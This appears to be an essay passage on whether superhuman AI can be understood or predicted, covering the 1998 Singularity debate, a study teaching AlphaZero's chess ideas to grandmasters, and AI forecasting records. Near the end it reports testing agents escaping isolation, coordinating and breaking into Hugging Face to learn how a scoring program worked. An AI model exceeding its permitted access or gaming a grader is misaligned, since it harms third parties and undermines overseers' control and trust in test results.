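Popper's argument is nevertheless the best reason to take these general limits seriously after the Singularity, because the argument is stronger when knowledge grows faster. Traffic engineers can predict jams because drivers next year will behave much as they do this year. An invention that replaced the car would make their models useless, and they cannot account for its details in advance. New knowledge can therefore make the statistical methods that get around the problem of unknown actions unreliable.

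Suppose that inventions upset the assumptions behind a city's transport plans once every 40 years on average, at random times. A ten-year plan then has about a 78% chance of ending before the next such invention. If these inventions came ten times as often, the chance would be about 8%. Planners with the same methods and skill would then be wrong far more often.

New knowledge would also influence more of what happens. Discoveries usually spread slowly, so forecasters often learn of them before they have had much effect. Machines that both made discoveries and ran much of the economy could shorten the delay between a discovery and its effects, though not remove it.

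People could ask the machines for forecasts, which would probably be better than their own for many purposes. But Popper's limit would apply to a machine too, because it cannot state the content of a discovery before someone has made it. Its forecasts would be most useful to people after it had made a discovery but before that discovery had affected everyone else.

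## Whether humans could understand superhuman thought

After a machine has made a discovery, people may want to understand it, especially if it is about to change their lives. Vinge doubted that they could, but several of his critics in the 1998 debate thought that people could understand a great deal about superhuman minds, given enough explanation.

### Understanding and prediction

The first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000. A child can confirm this with 99 additions and still not know why the total is 100 times 100. Square tiles show why. Three tiles placed around two sides of a single tile make a 2-by-2 square, five more make a 3-by-3 square, and each further odd number of tiles makes the next larger square. Anyone who has seen this also knows, without doing the addition, that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to a million.

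Understanding something, in this sense, means knowing why it holds well enough to work out what would happen in a different case. Understanding comes in degrees, and people can predict things without it. In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney used insects as an example. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for thousands of years. None of these insects understands anything about human society, but their behaviour fits the few facts about humans that affect them. Finney suggested that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about far more capable minds without understanding their thoughts.

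People can also understand things they could not have predicted. In *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post, Damien Sullivan (1998) pointed out that nobody in 1798 could have said how 1898 would turn out. But a patient teacher could have explained the telegraph to an educated person of 1798. Sullivan added that science-fiction writers are always wrong about the future and get into trouble only when they cannot imagine any possibilities at all. He thought that people could imagine plenty of possibilities, and that whatever did happen could very likely be explained to them.

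### The goldfish

Vinge based his doubts on an analogy with animals. In a 2008 interview that appears in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon, and that people would be in the same position once something smarter than them existed. In a 1995 magazine interview, excerpted in an Elon University archive, he compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals and called what follows "completely unknowable".

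Robin Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumes no creature can understand anything about those far more intelligent than it. He thought goldfish fail to understand humans because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which lets them express and pass on almost any idea. Computing has a similar divide. A pocket calculator cannot play chess even with a hundred extra buttons, but a slow early computer can, given a program, enough memory and enough time. On this view, humans have already crossed the divide, so a better mind would not be as incomprehensible to them as they are to goldfish.

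Hanson conceded that the best account of the most capable new minds might need concepts nobody had yet, but he saw little reason to think people could not develop these concepts or learn them from someone else. He gave the example of quantum computers, strange machines that researchers had learned a great deal about in only a few years of serious work.

One of his supporting claims is weaker. He wrote that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. A program of that period could store the sentence "grief fades slowly" and retrieve it on request, but few people would call that understanding grief. If storing and retrieving a sentence counts as understanding, the claim that people could understand superhuman minds is easy to defend but not very interesting.

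For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas other audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He still found a mild version of his claim very credible, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier ones.

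Vinge also described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but it would receive the results of vast unconscious processing, so from the outside it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People already work a little like this, since they recognise a friend's face without knowing how. But such a mind might be unable to explain its best ideas, because the reasoning behind them would be unconscious. Humans might then fail to understand an idea because nobody, including its inventor, could put it into words.

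Vinge had come to find this picture more plausible, but he wrote in the same reply that his intuition still supported the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He held the same view in 2003, when he told the interviewer Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

### Universality

Sullivan went further than Hanson. His thesis, which he called very vague, was that all undamaged human beings and any other thinking creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility". He imagined a superhuman mind that found every theorem humans have ever proved obvious, because its makers had built them in, much as evolution may have built a sense of small numbers into human brains. This mind would have an enormous head start and could quickly make new discoveries, but he thought a broad-minded human with enough time could learn whatever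 it found. He compared the gap to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes, whereas a difference in kind would be more like the one between any computer and a wristwatch.

Sullivan argued from Turing's work that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, so if a superhuman AI is a program, a person can carry out every step of its thinking. This claim is called universality. As Sullivan put it, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." The one exception he allowed was that the person might run out of memory.

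The argument establishes less than Sullivan wanted, because carrying out steps is not enough for understanding. A clerk who follows written instructions for Gaussian elimination can get the right switch settings without knowing why the method works. Sullivan also needs the premise that anyone who can carry out a program can come to understand why it works, which Turing's proof does not establish.

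Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, had replied to Sullivan that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, either it would not be one or he would be its peer. This doesn't follow either. Thousands of students learn relativity every year without becoming Einstein's equals, because understanding a good idea is much easier than having it first.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a fuller defence of universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". He observes that systems often become universal in a single jump. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, and Roman numerals run out of letters, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express every whole number. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump, and that only speed and memory now limit what people can understand. People can add to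 both with computers. He argues that anyone who claims there is a deeper limit is claiming that the world is not explicable, which he considers little better than appealing to the supernatural.

Deutsch's argument does not rule out a world that one kind of mind could explain and another could not, with nothing supernatural involved. Turing defined computation exactly, but nobody has defined explanation as exactly, so the claim that people can grasp every explanation remains a conjecture. A universal system may also lack the resources to do what it can do in principle. The ten digits can in principle express a googolplex in full, but the number has more digits than the visible universe has atoms.

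### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never reach that theory, however long it works. He thought humans are closed to the theory of how brains produce consciousness. People learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observation, but neither method shows them both experiences and neurons. McGinn argued that neither could supply the concept that links the two. In his view, a natural explanation exists, and another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

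The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn right only at prime-numbered junctions. Humans also have a particular biological inheritance. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and Chomsky expects that whatever makes some kinds of thought easy for people similarly puts others out of reach.

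Hanson could give the same answer about the rat as about the goldfish, since neither can think abstractly. Thomas Nagel describes a harder case for him in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that of people whose mental age stays at nine. They can talk, count and reason, so they are on the human side of Hanson's divide, but they cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like them, the equations would still be true, but nobody would know what they were missing. Nagel thinks ordinary adults may be in a similar position relative to some higher being.

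Sullivan's thesis avoids this case because it covers only "undamaged" humans, but that restriction makes the thesis look arbitrary. If a moderate loss of ability puts some truths out of reach, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ordinary adults had just enough ability to reach them all. A defender of universality has to say that the people in Nagel's example could learn the equations, perhaps over centuries, with smaller steps and better notes. Nobody can run that experiment, so the case counts against universality without refuting it.

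Notation sometimes lets people reason about things they cannot picture. For example, people can work out how many corners a four-dimensional cube has without being able to visualise it. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8. Each new dimension doubles the number, so a four-dimensional cube has 16. Mathematicians understand such objects well enough to prove theorems about them. If calculation can make up for a missing intuition, then in many apparent cases of closure people may just not have found the right notation yet.

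People may find it harder to understand feelings they cannot imagine than shapes they cannot picture. Nick Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people might correctly foresee a future full of intense pleasure without knowing what that pleasure would be like. He accepted that future minds could in this respect be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but thought that people could still usefully predict much of what those minds would do.

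Evidence will probably never settle whether there are ideas that humans cannot understand. Someone who has failed to understand an idea for fifty years might still succeed later, and understanding many ideas does not show that the next one is understandable too. Sullivan admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

### A proof with a billion steps

Suppose a machine proves a theorem in a billion steps, each so simple that a person can check it in one second. A reader who never slept would need almost 32 years to check them all. At eight hours a day, every day, the job would take about 95 years, so someone who started at 20 would finish at 115. A thousand readers could split the proof and finish in five weeks, but each would have read only a thousandth of it.

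Even the reader who reached the end at 115 might understand no more than the child with the 99 additions. To understand the proof, someone would need to find its equivalent of the tiles, an idea short enough to keep in mind and rich enough to account for the details. Mathematicians often find such an idea years after the first proof. Some true results may have no such idea behind them.

Chess offers a possible example. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build databases that give the best move in every position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, one side can force a win, but it takes nearly 550 moves against the best defence. The complete justification for each of the winner's moves is that it brings mate one move closer, yet strong players can make out little or no plan in most of them. The database contains only a very large table, so the difficulty does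 not come from superior intelligence.

### Verification without understanding

People can be sure that a result is correct without understanding how it was found. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can repeat the multiplication in a few minutes, but it doesn't show how Cole found the two factors.

Proof-checking software such as Lean extends this to whole arguments. A fairly small program checks every step against a fixed list of rules, so people need to trust only that program and the statement of the theorem. People could therefore be certain that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. For example, if software checked a 17-million-line proof in a day, a person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would still need about 97 years to read it.

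The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof were in a similar position. The Navier–Stokes proof has a different problem. Its paper and Lean code contain different arguments, so a mathematician who mastered the paper would have understood a proof that Lean had never checked. More results may have this problem as companies release them in bulk, the way OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts.

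A person can still insist on reasoning they can follow, as Levent Alpöge did with the Riemann Hypothesis. He could do this because a simpler version existed, and because he was directing the work and was willing to look for it.

A verified theorem is enough for many purposes. A programmer, for example, can rely on it without reading the proof. But someone who doesn't know why the theorem holds cannot easily tell whether a similar one would hold under slightly different conditions. People also have to understand what the theorem states, even if nobody reads the proof. Mathematicians have studied the Riemann Hypothesis for over a century and a half. A theorem about an object that a machine had just invented would have no such history, so people might be unsure what it meant even after its proof had been verified.

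### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides direct evidence that people can learn a stronger system's ideas. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It produces moves and evaluations but doesn't explain them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not have and teach them to four grandmasters. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

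AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers, which they called concepts, that could explain a plan lasting several moves. They preferred patterns that involved few of the numbers, because they thought a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. They then kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. They also tried to teach each concept to another AI program that did not have it, and dropped those it failed to learn. Finally, they used positions that illustrated the remaining concepts as puzzles.

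The four grandmasters were among the best players in the world, with three rated between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth just below. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred line of play. In the last stage they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

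| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Most of the gain came from the first two players, and the fourth solved one more puzzle than before.

The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more aggressive square, provoked a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king, which justifies the extra move. In one line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of that weakness. After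 seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn spoiled Black's plans and gave White a target. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but then found it in two of four new ones.

The teaching did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test but missed some of the reasons for it, and later chose a different move in a puzzle on the same concept. Players often mentioned the right move in their notes and then rejected it. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies.

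All four players went through the same stages, so no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Some of the improvement could have come from easier puzzles in the last test, or from players getting used to the kind of position the researchers tended to choose. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so a couple of lucky answers would change a player's score noticeably.

The paper concludes that AlphaZero may have knowledge that goes beyond what humans know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This is true of some of its knowledge, but the method could hardly have found any that people cannot grasp. The researchers discarded every concept that another program failed to learn from examples and showed the chess players only the remaining ones. A search for knowledge beyond human grasp would have to test people on the discarded concepts too, though their failure to learn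 one might only mean that the teaching was poor.

AlphaZero is also far below the threshold that the Singularity requires. It is superhuman at a few board games, and the grandmasters had spent their lives studying one of them. They already knew the rules and had a rich vocabulary for discussing the program's analysis. If a machine's best ideas belonged to a subject that no human had studied, people trying to learn them would start with much less relevant knowledge.

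### Understanding in time

Sullivan and Deutsch claim that people could understand anything explicable if they had enough time and memory. McGinn, Chomsky and Nagel hold that people might never understand some things even then. Neither side says how long a person would need, which matters more to anyone living through the change. For example, a parliament might have three weeks to vote on a machine's proposal that its members would need thirty years of study to understand.

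Sullivan thought that people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but that their knowledge might be out of date by the time they had it. He compared this to using an old computer chip to break codes that a far more advanced chip changes every day.

People could understand every machine-written paper they read and still fall further behind the machines. Suppose machines produce as much new science each year as people can study in ten. After 10 years, people who study it in order will have finished the machines' first year of work and will be nine years behind. After 30 years, they will be 27 years behind.

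If a tenth of the results matter far more than the rest, and people can tell which, they could read those first and keep up with them. They could also divide the work, as Hanson pointed out, since groups already understand things that no single member does. Machines could help by writing good explanations, because a skilful teacher can save a student years. But people who depend on machines to choose and explain what they read must be able to tell whether the choice was fair and the explanation accurate. They could partly test an explanation by using it to predict what happens in a new case, as the last stage of the chess experiment did.

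Some people might also enhance their own minds instead of waiting for explanations. Vinge recalled in the interview with Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with him in 1982 about nearly everything except the word "singularity". Moravec expected to take part in the transition and said, "I intend to ride that curve." He thought it would be smooth and quite clear to him because his own mind would improve along with the machines. Vinge granted that if people became smarter along the way, his claim about unintelligibility might be true but no longer matter. The claim would still matter to everyone who kept an ordinary human brain.

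## How well people have predicted AI systems so far

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has crossed the threshold of the Singularity, so past forecasts are only indirect evidence of what people could predict after one does. They are still relevant to the unpredictability argument. If better problem-solvers are harder to predict, people should already be getting worse at predicting AI systems as those systems improve.

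Forecasters have tried to predict when AI will gain an ability, whether a particular system will succeed at a new task, and what a system will do when left to act on its own. Their accuracy has varied greatly between these kinds of prediction.

### When abilities arrive

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was too early by at least a quarter of a century. In 1993, Vinge gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such machines within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left.

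Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far hardware had to go. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought the factor might be ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger one about 50, so a forecaster who knew the trend exactly could still have been wrong by decades.

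Recent forecasts are narrower, and events can prove them wrong within months. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, nearly five years early.

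The error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, and the best earlier models had solved one each. A score of 14% is about two problems, and 33% is five. But the institute also found that forecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their models had reached that standard.

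The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizons. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it forecast the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, when the best model's figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

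The median expert expected this horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about four months if the 80% horizon doubled every 89 days, METR's earlier estimate for the 50% horizon. The experts were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, though most of them had probably answered before seeing the Mythos figure.

People who expected rapid progress were better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows.

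| Quantity | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
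| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

The forecasting error on SWE-bench Verified may partly come from flaws in the test. Epoch doubted that flawed questions had held scores down. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model might have needed to get lucky, or to have memorized the expected answers, to reach 88%.

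The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a more ambitious forecast. It describes a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, with dated predictions along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the quantities it had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

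The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was two months at most.

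The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the forecasters preferred to average by category. The same team's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%. This does not show that progress sped up, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The team's largest error was about public attention to AI, which it had expected to grow much faster. The scenario's central prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, is not yet due.

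Some individual forecasters predicted much faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a claim that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none did.

Forecasts have been both too high and too low, and they were more accurate for test scores than for money or public opinion. These errors are weak evidence for the unpredictability argument, because the forecasters were estimating how fast human engineers, with growing help from machines, would improve AI. They did not have to anticipate the ideas of a superior mind. Forecasts of this kind will test the argument more directly as AI systems do more of the research.

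### Success on new tasks

Someone who wants to use an existing AI system needs to know whether it will succeed at a particular task. Its average test score does not help much, since a model that gets 80% of a test right may still fail an easy question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares what a question demands with what a model can do.

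The researchers wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with examples at every level. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

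Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers correctly half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, however strong it is on the third. To make more exact forecasts, they trained a simple statistical program on each model's past successes and failures. The program uses a new question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

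Zhou and colleagues judged the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecast gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the method scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same forecasts directly from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

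A final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article named after the method, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The 2025 version of the paper instead reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the same as accuracy. For example, OpenAI's o1 model answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so someone who predicted success every time would have had 84% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

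The method assumes that a fairly small set of abilities underlies all cognitive tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the method's designers fixed this set in advance instead of trying to discover every ability from data, and that the abilities may apply to people, animals and machines. If a superhuman system relied on an ability that none of the scales covers, the method could miss the reason for its success. Even for present systems, the collection has few questions above level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scale for such questions, but somebody still has to judge how demanding each problem is, which is difficult when no one has solved it.

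Later work extends the approach to agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which programming tasks an agent will complete by separately estimating the contributions of its language model and the surrounding software. The forecasts were considerably less reliable on benchmarks not used in the fitting, and the paper recommends treating the forecasts as a rough first estimate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rated questions but studies propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

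### What a system will do

The best-known case of a machine surprising people came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge than players normally would at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Such a move scores about 13 bits on the measure of surprise that Yampolskiy suggests, compared with 5.2 bits for one of 37 equally likely chess moves.

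AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. The result surprised people too, including Lee, who had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He had judged the program by its games against a weaker professional five months earlier, and it had improved since. As Vingean uncertainty implies, an accurate rating of AlphaGo's strength would have been enough to predict the winner without predicting any moves. The stronger player can also fail to predict the weaker one. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo's network also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and he won.

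Unlike AlphaGo, which could only choose among legal moves, software agents can act outside the tasks they are given. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills in a setup meant to keep them isolated from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

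OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. In 1993, Vinge thought the event that set off the Singularity might surprise even the researchers involved. The break-in was a far smaller event, but it also surprised the people running the tests.

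Investigators could partly explain the agents' behaviour afterwards. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers. This is plausible for systems whose training rewards high scores, but it does not by itself explain why 700 agents took part and about 500 did not.

Safety researchers could have predicted in general terms that some agents would seek high scores in ways their testers had not intended, because AI systems have done this for years. Predicting an attack on that company in that week would have been far harder. But human hackers also break into companies, so the incident does not show that the agents surprised people by thinking better than humans do. OpenAI's staff had relied on isolation that failed, and without it they were watching a large group of agents that could influence one another.

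The agents' earlier behaviour might not have been enough to predict the attack, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer with unlimited records of an AI system's past decisions could infer about its decisions in a changed environment. For example, a delivery robot that has only worked in dry weather may or may not have learned that wet ramps are slippery. Its record is the same either way, so the observer cannot tell whether it will use a ramp in the rain.

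The observer may still be able to rule out some decisions. If stairs are a bad choice under every account of the robot's beliefs that fits the record, the robot will not take them. The paper calls behaviour weakly predictable when the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable when only one decision is left. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the excluded decisions include the dangerous ones.

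Testers could also ask a model what it would do, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives them little reason to trust the answer. On the paper's scale of predictive success, a model's answers about itself scored 0.24 for predicting its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35 for predicting that same model's behaviour. The answers seem to reflect fairly well how AI assistants behave in general, but very little of how each model differs from the rest.

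General knowledge of that kind is useful for some forecasts and nearly useless for others. Models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so only about 4% of the measurable variation in their capability was specific to one model. In tests of how models behave as agents, about 97% of the variation was specific to one model. Someone who had studied a dozen other systems could roughly predict which questions a new one would get wrong, but very little about how it would behave as an agent, such as what it would do with a network connection.

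### Whether prediction gets worse as capability rises

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that more capable models were more predictable, the opposite of what the unpredictability argument would suggest. They gave models of varying strength 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and guessing the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions, and then tried to predict a model's answers to some of the questions from its answers to the rest.

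Their method assumes that a single number, z, sums up how likely the model takes the disease to be. If the instructions are to test anyone whose risk is above a threshold τ, the chance P that the model recommends a test is given by

L(P) = α + β·(L(z) − L(τ))

where L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p, α is a general lean towards or against testing, and β measures how consistently the model follows its own estimate. Take a threshold of one in three, a patient whose risk the model puts at 20%, and α = 0. With β = 1, the model wrongly recommends a test a third of the time. With β = 5, it does so only 3% of the time.

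Weak models' choices were only loosely related to z, while strong models applied the threshold almost exactly. For the strongest models, the forecasts ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. These forecasts also stayed accurate for areas and wordings not used in the fitting, much more so than the forecasts for weaker models.

This result is compatible with the limit on predicting a better problem-solver's actions, because that limit applies to people predicting without the system's help, and Smolin and Wilder used the model's own answers to similar questions. They also restricted the model to actions they had chosen and a goal they had given it, and an agent in the world has neither restriction.

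The figures from Zhou and colleagues show a less regular pattern. "Reasoning" models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | No | 10% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | No | 38% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | Yes | 35% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | Yes | 56% | 0.68 |
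| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.71 |

Among the older, non-reasoning models, the stronger ones were easier to predict. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model of all, was much harder to predict than GPT-4o, but two small DeepSeek models that failed often were about as hard to predict as o1. Great ability therefore can't be the whole explanation, and o1's result supports the unpredictability argument less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make o1 fail, but that can't fully explain the DeepSeek results either. Success on unfamiliar tests may be harder to forecast for reasoning models in general.

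Greater ability probably makes AI systems easier to predict by removing random mistakes, and harder to predict by adding good ideas that the forecaster would not have had. Studies that offer a short list of choices, or record only whether answers are right or wrong, mostly detect the first effect. AlphaGo's Move 37 is an example of the second, and none of these studies measures how often such moves occur as systems improve.

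A direct test would be to give the same open-ended task to a series of increasingly capable agents. Before each run, people would record separate forecasts of what the agent would do and how likely it was to succeed. The unpredictability argument implies that forecasts of actions should get worse as the agents become more capable, while Yudkowsky's view implies that forecasts of success should get better, at least while the agents keep to the task.

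## What can be predicted, and what that means for planning

Nobody has a track record of predicting a society run by superhuman machines, so predictions about what follows the Singularity must rest on something that would still hold there. Participants in the 1998 debate disagreed about whether anything would. Yudkowsky wrote that everyday expectations rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would survive. The writer Damien Broderick thought that the lessons of history might be useless, except perhaps for the rules of game theory and the laws of physics.

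### Limits from physics and mathematics

Nielsen argued that even a Dominant AI, one that had taken control in every area where people care about being dominant, would have to obey physical law. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Nobody has seen either happen, and Nielsen concluded that faster-than-light communication is very likely impossible. If so, any machine that sent a question to the nearest star beyond the Sun would wait more than eight years for a reply.

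The same limit would affect machines on Earth. A signal that follows the surface at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the planet and return. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that would feel like about 37 hours, so fast minds on different continents could not work together as closely as fast minds in one building.

In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two. Suppose a copying machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 00 and 11. From (0 + 1)/√2 it therefore produces (00 + 11)/√2. But two real copies of the original would be

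(0 + 1)/√2 × (0 + 1)/√2 = (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2

This is a different state, so the machine has failed to copy its input. It follows that no eavesdropper, however intelligent, can secretly copy a key that someone sends as unknown quantum states. (The eavesdropper could still bribe the person who receives it.)

The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen inferred that people can discover limits on future technology by working out the consequences of laws they already have, without knowing any details of the technology.

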